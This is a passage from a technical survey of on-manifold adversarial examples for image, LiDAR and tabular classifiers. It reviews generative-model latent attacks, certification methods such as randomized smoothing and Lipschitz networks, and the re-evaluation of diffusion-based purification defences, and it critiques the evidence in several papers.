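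Rendered objects offer an intermediate test. Madan and colleagues produced about half a million images of three-dimensional models from 11 categories, using ten numbers to describe the camera and eleven to describe each light. Starting from images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, an evolutionary search that changed only the camera found an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing only the lights led to an error in 42% of cases. The object stays the same, so its label does too, although some views may be hard for a person to recognise.

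These errors are much more common than on Squiggles, but the network was also much less accurate, at 75% on the test set. Among the seven networks that Madan and colleagues tested, camera attacks succeeded 85% of the time against the least accurate (58% test accuracy) and 45% of the time against the most accurate (82%). The pattern suggests that on-manifold vulnerability is closely related to ordinary test error. Madan and colleagues instead take the results as evidence that errors lie near the true boundaries between classes. They could confirm this on the cubes, but not on the rendered objects, because nobody can say exactly where the boundaries between those categories are.

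Noise training has already proved a weaker defence on photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images still misclassify many randomly perturbed copies of most test images. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to work somewhat better on a version of ImageNet with more images and cleaner labels, but they expect ordinary networks trained on that version to still have adversarial examples.

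## Experiments with manifolds learned by generative models

No formula describes the manifold of real photographs, so researchers who want to attack a classifier along it must first learn a decoder from examples. They usually use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a mixture of the two. A VAE trains an encoder to compress each input into a short code and a decoder to rebuild the input from that code, while pushing the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution. A GAN trains its decoder against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. It has no encoder, so researchers find a photograph's code by searching for the one whose decoded image is closest to the photograph.

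A learned decoder defines a perturbation set in four steps:

1. Encode the original input x as a code z.
2. Add a change ζ in which no entry is larger than η.
3. Decode the result into dec(z + ζ).
4. Keep the decoded input only if its true label is still y.

The attack searches the resulting latent ball for the input with the highest loss:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y).

To keep the label, researchers either train one decoder per class, as Stutz and colleagues did, or choose η small enough that the label should survive. (Others learn the perturbation set itself, from pairs of original and altered images.)

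### Three errors of approximation

Reconstruction error is the difference between x and dec(enc(x)), the decoder's output when the code is unchanged. Because of this error, the attack starts from a slightly different image, which may be harder or easier to classify than the original. This can affect accuracy considerably. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs reconstructed by a generator. It classified 74.7% of reconstructed test images correctly, but only 67.2% of the original photographs.

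A learned manifold can also omit real inputs, because no permitted code produces them. An attack can't find errors on those inputs, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. Unrealistic decoded images make it look less robust than it is, because the evaluation counts errors on inputs that never occur. The label of such an image may also be unclear, even if it came from the right class's decoder.

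Measures that guard against unrealistic images can also leave more real images out of the perturbation set. Stutz and colleagues restricted all ten entries of each code to between −2 and 2, which kept the search near the codes most common in the decoder's training. But if the codes of real images follow a standard Gaussian, about 37% of them have at least one entry outside that range.

### True and learned manifolds of letters

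Stutz and colleagues built their FONTS dataset to compare a learned manifold with the true one. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and applied 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scale and rotation to each letter in each font, which produced 1.12 million images of 28×28 pixels. Six numbers describe each transformation, and the program that applies it is differentiable, so a gradient attack can backpropagate through it as it would through a decoder. They then trained a VAE-GAN hybrid on the same images.

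They trained the same kind of model on three real datasets: EMNIST (an enlarged version of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and CelebA (celebrity faces that the classifier had to label male or female).

On FONTS, attacks through the true decoder moved and rotated the letters. Attacks through the learned decoder were less pronounced and often changed a letter's boldness or fine details. Attacks through the true decoder could not change boldness because they held the font fixed. The two latent balls therefore contained different images, even though η was 0.3 for both.

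On the real datasets, successful attacks made changes that a person could describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. On CelebA, most of the attack images did not look realistic, so the errors found there are weak evidence of how classifiers behave on real faces.

### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles

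Stutz and colleagues also measured how far ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial examples lie from the manifold. For each adversarial example on FONTS, they searched the transformations of the original letter, in the same font, for the one closest to the example. This was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the length of the perturbation, which means the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

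They had no exact manifold for EMNIST, so they used a flat approximation spanned by the differences between the test image and 50 neighbouring images. The distance to the manifold was again close to the length of the perturbation.

They also explain why this should happen. If training has made the loss almost constant along the manifold, the gradient has almost no component in that direction. An attack that follows the gradient then has to leave the manifold to raise the loss.

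The measurement is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because a perturbation in nearly any direction would give a similar result. On a flat six-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions, a random perturbation moves a point away from the manifold by 99.6% of the perturbation's length. With the 50-dimensional approximation for EMNIST, the figure is 96.8%. The results do rule out attacks that mostly follow the manifold, but they can't show whether attacks leave it because doing so is more effective or only because few directions stay on it. Kindermans and Staats's split of each Squiggles attack is more informative, since it compared how much damage the two parts did, not just their lengths.

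### On-manifold training helps less when the generator is worse

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and averaged the results of five networks for each training set size. Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell as the training set grew. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST. They were less closely related on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to decoded images that differed too much from real ones.

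They then used the latent ball for adversarial training, training on the worst images decoded from it instead of the usual altered images. With the true FONTS decoder, this lowered test error considerably, especially with few training images. The learned FONTS decoder was good enough to preserve the gain. The gain was still clear on EMNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose manifolds are harder to learn.

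A further experiment suggests that the generator was the cause. Stutz and colleagues dropped the learned decoder and let the attack choose how to shift, shear, scale and rotate the real image. Training on these transformed images restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it worked better than applying the same kinds of transformation at random. On-manifold training can therefore help on Fashion-MNIST if the altered images are realistic. It also doesn't require a generative model if someone can list harmless changes in advance.

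More training data lowered test error but hardly changed the success rate of ordinary ball attacks, except against adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that accuracy and ball robustness need not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had used an artificial dataset to argue that they must, but on that dataset the adversary is allowed to change an input's true label, which Stutz and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example rules out.

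On FONTS, adversarial training on balls needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the network has to learn to handle noise patterns off the manifold as well as the task itself.

### Average error and worst-case error

Stutz and colleagues go further and say that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". They argue that an on-manifold adversarial example is an input the data distribution could produce, so misclassifying it is an ordinary generalization error. This is correct for each example if the decoder is accurate and the label has not changed, but it doesn't follow that test error and on-manifold robust accuracy measure the same thing.

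Test error is the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong. On-manifold robustness depends on the probability that a random input has an error somewhere in its latent ball. Both the location of the errors and their total probability affect this.

Suppose that the codes follow a standard Gaussian and that the classifier errs on 1% of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least 2.1% of the codes then lie within η = 0.3 of an error. This minimum occurs when the errors fill one side of a hyperplane. But the errors could instead form a grid of tiny spots 0.6 apart in every coordinate. Every latent ball would then contain an error, even though the spots' total probability could be arbitrarily small. A test error of 1% is therefore compatible with on-manifold robust accuracy anywhere from zero to 97.9%, and the two measures must agree only when the classifier makes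 no errors.

The close relationship in the experiments probably arose because the networks differed mainly in how much data they were trained on. If their errors were arranged in similar ways, fewer errors would improve both measures. The same relationship may not hold between networks trained by different methods. Stutz and colleagues note that, with a perfect decoder, on-manifold training finds hard images "irrespective of their likelihood". This worst-case objective differs from an average one, which weights images by their likelihood.

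### Photographs that lie exactly on a generator's manifold

Lin and colleagues provide a sharper test with photographs. To avoid the uncertainty of a learned manifold, they changed the data to fit the generator. They selected 76,680 images from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained StyleGAN, a GAN known for detailed images, on the training portion. They then replaced every photograph with the closest image the generator could produce, measuring closeness by a combination of pixel differences and a learned measure of visual similarity. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all exactly on the generator's manifold.

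This removes reconstruction error for the images in the dataset and ensures that none of them falls in a missing region, but it doesn't guarantee that every nearby code decodes to a realistic image. Lin and colleagues also used one generator for all ten classes and assumed that the label stays the same throughout a latent ball of radius 0.02.

They trained ResNet-50 networks in several ways and attacked each one in a pixel ball of ℓ∞ radius 4/255 and in the latent ball. The last column gives accuracy on the original photographs without an attack.

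| Training | OM-ImageNet, no attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 67.2% |
| On pixel balls | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 71.1% |
| On latent balls, one-step attack | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 79.2% |
| On latent balls, five-step attack | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73.9% |
| On both kinds of ball | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 74.7% |

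The ordinary network had an average error of about 25% on the test images, but its worst-case error was almost 100%, because nearly every image had a misclassified point in its latent ball. Of the two networks trained on latent balls, the one-step version was more accurate and the five-step version was more robust to latent attacks. If on-manifold robustness were just generalization, the more accurate network should also have been the more robust one.

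The claim about training is better supported. Both kinds of latent training raised accuracy on OM-ImageNet and on the original photographs. But every network had trained on rebuilt images, so the comparison on photographs favours methods that tolerate small differences between rebuilt and original images. It doesn't include a network trained on the photographs.

Training against perturbations in one kind of ball gave little protection against perturbations in the other. One would expect this if the latent ball reaches images outside the pixel ball, and the pixel ball contains mostly off-manifold changes that latent training never produces.

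Lin and colleagues' method, dual manifold adversarial training, trains a network to reduce the sum of the worst loss in the pixel ball and the worst loss in the latent ball. The network kept almost all of the robustness to pixel attacks and much of the robustness to latent ones. The method also helped against changes the network had not trained on. Compared with training on pixel balls alone, it raised accuracy from 19.8% to 31.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an ℓ2 attack.

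The method never applies a latent change and a pixel change to the same image. As Zhang and colleagues' example with slots showed, a classifier can withstand each kind of change separately and still fail when an adversary combines them. The scores for the two attacks in the table can't rule out this weakness.

### Generators compared with flat subspaces

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* examines how much of the vulnerability of trained networks is due to on-manifold examples. It approximates the manifold in two ways, first with a generator that takes the class label as an extra input. All but one of the ImageNet results match Lin and colleagues', so they aren't a second test, but the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are new.

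| Data | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | On pixel balls | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | On latent balls | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| MNIST | On both | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel balls | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent balls | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
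| CIFAR-10 | On both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

The MNIST results show the difference between average and worst-case error even more clearly than the OM-ImageNet results do. All four MNIST networks have a test error between 1.2% and 1.6%, but their accuracy under the latent attack ranges from 10.7% to 96.8%. Some of the failures may be on unrealistic digits, but test error alone still could not have predicted which networks would withstand the attack.

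On CIFAR-10, latent training lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, but it raised accuracy on OM-ImageNet. A poor generator would explain the difference and fit the pattern that Stutz and colleagues found across their datasets. A latent radius large enough to blur the classes together would also explain it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two possibilities.

The paper's results don't support its general conclusion that on-manifold (latent) attacks are more powerful than ordinary pixel attacks. The latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but weaker against the ordinary MNIST network. The comparison also depends on the radii, which for CIFAR-10 were 0.1 in latent code units and 8/255 in pixel units. No conversion makes these radii equivalent, so a larger latent radius could reverse any result in which the pixel attack was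 stronger.

The paper's other approximation does allow a fair comparison. It finds the directions in which a class's training images vary most and restricts the attack to the subspace they span, within a fixed-radius ℓ2 ball around the original image. For the off-manifold case, it restricts the same attack to the directions of least variation. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 12% when the attack was restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variation, to 22% when it was restricted to the 500 of least variation, and to about 5% when it could use any direction.

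This suggests that classifiers are not always weakest in the directions in which images hardly vary, although several of the theories about unused coordinates suggest they would be. But a 500-dimensional subspace has far more dimensions than the manifold, whose estimated dimension is at most 34. At any one image, more than 460 of the subspace's directions would lead off the manifold. The experiment therefore compares high-variance with low-variance directions, and provides much less evidence about the difference between on-manifold and off-manifold ones.

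The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to use. For 1,000 directions, the paper reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% but is inconsistent about which subspace each belongs to. Both are lower than the 73.22% it reports for the whole ball. At the same radius, this is possible only if the attack on the whole ball missed many errors that the restricted attacks found.

### Diffusion models and the problem of measuring realism

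Newer work often uses diffusion models as the generator because they produce more convincing images. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies one to driving scenes. The network under test turns images from a car's cameras into a map of lanes and road boundaries. The diffusion model re-renders a real scene with different shadows or road surfaces, while a second input constrains it to the true road layout. Like a class-specific decoder, this input is meant to keep the correct output the same, which here is the map.

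The altered scenes reduced the number of road boundaries the network detected from 8.1 to 3.4 per scene, a drop of 58%. A pixel attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 caused a drop of 72%. The altered scenes could also make the network detect about two extra boundaries per scene, which the pixel attack failed to do.

Whether these are on-manifold errors depends on how realistic the scenes are. Wang and colleagues used two AI models that interpret images to classify scenes as realistic or not. The two models accepted 80% and 84% of the scenes altered by the diffusion model, compared with 97% and 99% of unaltered scenes and 52% and 28% of those changed by the pixel attack. By this measure, the diffusion model stays much closer to real scenes than the pixel attack, but 16–20% of its altered scenes still fail. In the categories where the two models did not accept or reject everything, their agreement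 on individual images was only slightly better than chance.

Photographs of a real road avoid this difficulty because they are on the manifold by definition. On a closed road, Wang and colleagues drew rough chalk copies of two of the patterns they had found, and the predicted map changed as intended both times. Two cases can't show how common such errors are. But the network also missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered samples, so on-manifold errors were common even without a search for the worst ones.

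In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) attack networks that label every point of a LiDAR scan (distances measured with laser pulses) as road, car, building and so on. Their diffusion model generates a scan to match a given map of labels, and the gradient of the attacked network's loss steers the later steps. Because the method doesn't start from a real scan, there is no latent ball, and the perturbation set is closer to the class manifold, with a map of labels in place of a single class.

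The generated scans differ greatly from real ones even without an attack. The networks' scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, out of 100. On unattacked generated scans, the two networks scored 9.2 and 18.9, lower than on real scans. A medium-strength attack cut the first score by 47%, to about 4.9. Much of that network's failure on the attacked scans is therefore not due to the attack, and one can't tell how it would have responded to a real scan with the same changes.

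Bouras and colleagues measure realism by comparing the statistics of generated and real scans, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The medium attack scored 108.6, close to the 106.9 for unattacked generated scans, and the strongest attack scored 136.1. But an ordinary attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.016 scored 107.8 and cut the network's performance by 92%. Small off-manifold changes barely affect this measure, so an attack can score well even if it leaves the manifold.

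### Tables of data and apparent robustness

In tabular data such as loan applications, a change of occupation is a jump of fixed size, while income can change by any amount, and ℓ2 distance has no natural way to weigh one against the other. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a VAE that encodes categorical and numerical columns in one continuous latent space, and compared latent attacks with ordinary ones on six datasets and three types of classifier.

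The German credit dataset shows how a weak generator can make a classifier look robust. It has only 1,000 rows, and the VAE reconstructed just 74% of the categorical entries correctly. Latent attacks on it succeeded at most 18.1% of the time, while ordinary attacks on the same classifiers succeeded between 87.8% and 100% of the time. On a dataset of electricity prices with over 45,000 rows, the VAE reconstructed nearly all categorical entries correctly, and latent attacks succeeded more often than ordinary ones, up to 88.8% of the time. The credit classifiers may be no more robust along the true manifold, since a decoder trained on so few rows may return typical applicants, who are easy to classify.

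To check whether altered rows still look like real data, He and colleagues measured how far the rows' codes lie from the centre of the training codes, allowing for the spread in each direction. On a dataset of phishing websites, this test flagged every row from the ordinary attacks as an outlier, but only 8% to 18% of the rows from their own latent attack. However, the attack and the test used the same VAE, and the attack penalizes moving the code too far. On the electricity data, the test flagged no rows from the ordinary attacks, although those attacks ignore how the columns depend on one another. The test can miss such rows because an encoder can assign an ordinary code to an input well off the manifold.

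The printed formula also wrongly compares the distance with a threshold for the squared distance. For a code of eight numbers, this would make the limit 15.5 instead of 3.9, which would let through many outliers if the software does the same.

He and colleagues also count every change of prediction as a success, without checking whether the true label has changed. A small latent change usually leaves the object in an image recognisable. But a change in an applicant's debts and income may make the applicant a worse risk, in which case the new prediction is correct.

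### Rare classes and the risk off the manifold

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* brings a learned manifold into ball training. It deals with datasets in which some classes have up to 100 times as many images as others. The paper argues that when a class has few examples, ordinary adversarial training spends its effort on altered images that don't resemble the class at all. It therefore changes the search during training to

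max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · d(x + δ) ].

Here d is the squared distance between the network's internal features for the altered image and the nearest output of a small generator for class y. The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes leaving this manifold of features. The altered image may still be anywhere in the pixel ball, and it can lie off the manifold of images even if its features are close to the feature manifold.

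The generator may be a poor approximation. Its training objective, as printed, compares the output for a random code with a random member of the class. The best output for every code is then the class average, so the learned manifold would be a single point. Searching longer for the nearest code would then make no difference, but the paper reports that it improves results, so the actual training procedure probably differs from the printed formula.

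According to the paper's theorem, the robust risk over the whole ball is at most the training objective plus a term that shrinks like 1/λ. The proof omits the off-manifold part of the risk because off-manifold inputs are improbable under the data distribution, but an adversary doesn't draw inputs from that distribution. The size of the omitted part depends on how often the worst input x* in the ball around an original x lies off the manifold. The experiments on FONTS and EMNIST suggest that, for images, this happens for close to 100% of originals.

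The rest of the proof has a separate fault, because it adds the penalty λd to the loss while the training objective subtracts it. Subtracting a penalty can only lower the maximum. Apart from a term that spaces the classes evenly, the training objective is therefore never larger than the robust risk, and a low value of it doesn't limit that risk. A valid bound takes one line. For each original x,

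L(x*) = [ L(x*) − λ · d(x*) ] + λ · d(x*) ≤ (penalised maximum at x) + λ · d(x*),

where L(x*) is short for the loss at x*. Averaging over the data gives

robust risk ≤ average penalised maximum + λ · E[ d(x*) ].

For a fixed network, the extra term grows with λ instead of shrinking. It is small only if the worst inputs stay near the manifold, which the proof assumes but should establish.

The method may still work. The paper reports its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, over the full ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, robust accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 24.6% for standard adversarial training. (Another table in the paper gives 31.5% for the same setting.) For the rare classes, it was 20.0%, compared with 11.2%. The manifold penalty accounts for only part of this gain. Adding it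 alone to a slightly stronger baseline raised robust accuracy by 1.7 percentage points overall and 3.7 points for the rare classes.

By contrast, the networks that Lin and colleagues trained only on latent balls had almost no ball robustness. The gains here probably occur because the penalty guides the search but doesn't restrict it to the manifold, so the network still trains on pixel changes that lead off the manifold.

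## Certificates, and defences that project inputs onto the manifold

The robust accuracies reported so far all come from attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate removes that risk but requires an argument that covers every member of the perturbation set. For the Euclidean ball, two short arguments work even for large networks, and neither needs a model of the data.

### Randomized smoothing

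Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier whose robustness is easier to prove. To classify x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. If f gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere in the ℓ2 ball around x of radius

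R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.32. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 0.58.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. Changing x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. All we know about f is that it gives the winning label on 90% of the original cloud. The worst possible f would put its other 10% where the moved cloud gains most, which is beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For a Gaussian cloud, that boundary lies 1.28σ, or 0.32, from x. If x moves 0.32 towards it, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, the original label still has a majority. In general, its share of the vote after the move is at least

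Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Only the length of δ appears in this formula, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions. A change along the data manifold therefore gets the same guarantee as a change of equal length away from it, and the certified changes form an ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be certified from p alone, because for any change longer than R, a classifier with a flat boundary has the same p and switches its label.

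The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size. However, p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p might still be slightly below 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

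The network f also has to classify very noisy images well. On an ImageNet picture, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. Ordinary training includes no such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy ones. To certify a radius of 0.5 with this noise, f must label at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly. They achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at that radius, meaning that the classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

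### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The other argument bounds how fast a network's output can change. Suppose the sign of a score decides between two classes. If the score changes by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below |score|/K can reverse its sign. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid K for a deep network, but it is usually far too large to be useful.

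*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building a network from layers that never increase ℓ2 distances. It relies mainly on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. K is then 1 for the whole network, and the certificate needs no sampling and has no chance of error. The construction again depends on the geometry of ℓ2 distance.

| Source | Data | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
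|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |

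The figures from Hu and colleagues are the best in their comparison of methods that bound K. At radius 1 on ImageNet, however, they are well below what Cohen and colleagues had achieved with randomized smoothing seven years earlier, although on only 500 test images. The CIFAR-10 radii are all smaller than the usual 0.5.

### Learned perturbation sets

Fog or a change of lighting can move a photograph far outside any of these balls. Nobody has a formula for all the ways fog can alter a picture, but it is easy to collect examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs that each consist of an original image x and a changed version x̃. The generator g takes x and a code z and returns an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set is

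S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This is a latent ball, but its codes describe only the change to the image. The original image supplies everything else, so the generator doesn't have to learn what a dog looks like to add fog to a picture of one.

Wong and Kolter require two properties of such a set. The "necessary subset" property holds if, for each real pair, S(x) contains an image within a small error of x̃. Otherwise an adversary could use real changes that the set leaves out. The "sufficient likelihood" property holds if codes drawn at random give x̃ a high enough probability on average, which makes random samples from the set useful as training data. They prove that a conditional VAE, whose decoder also receives the original image, has both properties if its training objective reaches a good enough value.

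Neither property excludes unrealistic images from the set. A generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the first property. The second discourages this only on average, so a few codes may still decode to images that no weather or camera could produce. An attack searches for these codes if they raise the loss.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of severe corruption, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Wong and Kolter tested classifiers within latent balls of radius 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images.

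| Training | Corrupted images | Three unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the corrupted images | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the generator | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On worst cases from the generator | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

(The paper's text compares the 66.1% with 17.8%, but the 17.8% belongs to the larger radius.) At radius 3.9, random samples account for most of the improvement, while the search for worst cases matters more at 10.2. The attacks use the same generator as the training, which favours the last two rows. The first two columns are a fairer test because they use real corruptions, and the generator still helps by 3 to 5 percentage points there.

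To obtain certificates, Wong and Kolter apply randomized smoothing to the latent codes z. They add Gaussian noise to z, decode, classify and take the majority vote, and Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius in the latent space. They certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 but none at 10.2, where a certificate would have required all 10,000 noisy votes to agree even at the highest noise level they tried. Small latent radii mostly contain mild changes such as defocus blur and JPEG compression, while fog, frost and snow lie farther out. On photographs of rooms under 25 different lightings, where the task was to label the material at each pixel, they certified 12.4% of pixels at the median radius.

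This latent certificate has a gap that the pixel version does not. In the pixel version, adding noise to an altered image x + δ gives the same cloud as the one around x, shifted by δ, so the classifier can vote on whatever image it receives. In the latent version, the proof compares votes on g(noise, x) with votes on g(δ + noise, x), both decoded from the original x. A classifier in use would receive only the altered image x′ = g(δ, x) and vote on g(noise, x′). The two votes are sure to agree only if making two changes in a row is the same as making one change with the sum of their codes. Nothing in the training ensures this, and on CIFAR-10 the generator had started only from uncorrupted images. The certificate therefore applies when the system knows the original image, which an adversary would withhold.

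### Proofs over the outputs of a generator

Another approach is to compute exactly how the decoder and the classifier transform a set of codes. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and draw a straight line between the two codes. Decoding the points along this line gives pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. They aim to prove that a network that detects attributes such as "bald" or "young" gives the same answer for all of these pictures.

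The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear between the points where one of its units switches on or off. The method cuts the line at these points, so each piece stays straight as it passes through a layer. The number of pieces can grow too large for memory, so the method replaces some groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them. A box also contains points off the line, so using one can make a proof fail, but it can't make a false claim pass.

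Many methods for certifying balls enclose the possible values at each layer in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. When the inputs are images of a turning head, such a set includes the pixel-by-pixel average of a face looking left and the same face looking right, which isn't a picture of a face. In Mirman and colleagues' tests, the convex methods proved nothing. A ball is already convex, so a convex set that encloses it at the input need not include any points outside it.

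For one face, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of 40 attributes stay the same throughout the turn of the head. They also moved the code of a face in the direction that adds a moustache, and proved that 30 of the 40 attributes were unaffected. The "no beard" detector's answer did change, and they showed that it gave its original answer on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Each bound for the turning head took less than 50 seconds to compute.

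These proofs cover a one-dimensional line in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* makes the lines more useful by assigning independent kinds of change to perpendicular directions, so that moving along one does not alter the others. The line-cutting method needs piecewise-linear units. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, discusses certificates against real-world shifts for networks with S-shaped units, which are not piecewise linear.

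This kind of certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every image the decoder produces from the stated codes. The proof treats the decoder and classifier as a single function, so it is valid however bad the decoder is, but the decoder determines which real photographs the certificate covers. If no code on the line produces a particular real view of the head, it doesn't cover that view. It may not even cover the original photograph, because the line starts at the decoder's reconstruction of it.

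Mirman and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the result. If one trusts the decoder to show a turning head and nothing else, the proof certifies the classifier. If one trusts the classifier, the proof certifies that the decoder preserves the attribute. If one trusts neither, the proof establishes only that the two networks are consistent with each other, which they could be even if both were wrong.

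In principle, a ball certificate could extend the guarantee from decoded images to real ones. Every real altered image would have to lie within distance r of some decoded image, and the classifier would have to be certified on the ball of radius r around each decoded image. But r would have to be large. Wong and Kolter report an average squared error of 0.005 per coordinate between real corrupted CIFAR-10 images and the closest images their generator could produce. Over 3,072 coordinates, this is an ℓ2 distance of about 4, or about 1 if they rescaled the pixel values in the usual way before measuring. Either distance is more than twice the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table of ball certificates, and a guarantee would have to cover the worst error, not just a typical one.

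### Moving an input back to the manifold

A generative model can also be part of a defence. If most adversarial examples lie off the manifold, a system could move each input back to the manifold before classifying it. PixelDefend (Song et al., 2018) adjusts pixels within a small limit to make the image more probable under a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input with the closest image that a GAN can produce.

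Defense-GAN approximates the projection in Fawzi and colleagues' factor-of-two theorem, whose guarantee requires a perfect decoder and a perfect search. Kindermans and Staats note that defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record in practice. They cite a 2018 re-evaluation by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who found that many published defences had only made the gradient hard to compute or follow, so that gradient-based attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

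Diffusion models revived the idea of projecting inputs onto the manifold. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the input, removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change, and the denoising is meant to return the image to the manifold. The paper reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, comparable to adversarial training.

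DiffPure is hard to evaluate because an attack needs the gradient of the entire process, which consists of dozens of denoising steps, each with its own random noise. The original evaluation approximated this gradient to save memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a more accurate approximation, which lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) measured almost the same accuracy with an attack that builds partly on Lee and Kim's work. Other purification defences lost even more robust accuracy.

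| Defence | Source of the comparison | Weaker evaluation | Stronger evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | *ADBM* | 71.3% | 45.8% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | Lee and Kim | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP (similar to diffusion) | Lee and Kim | 66.9% | 33.5% |
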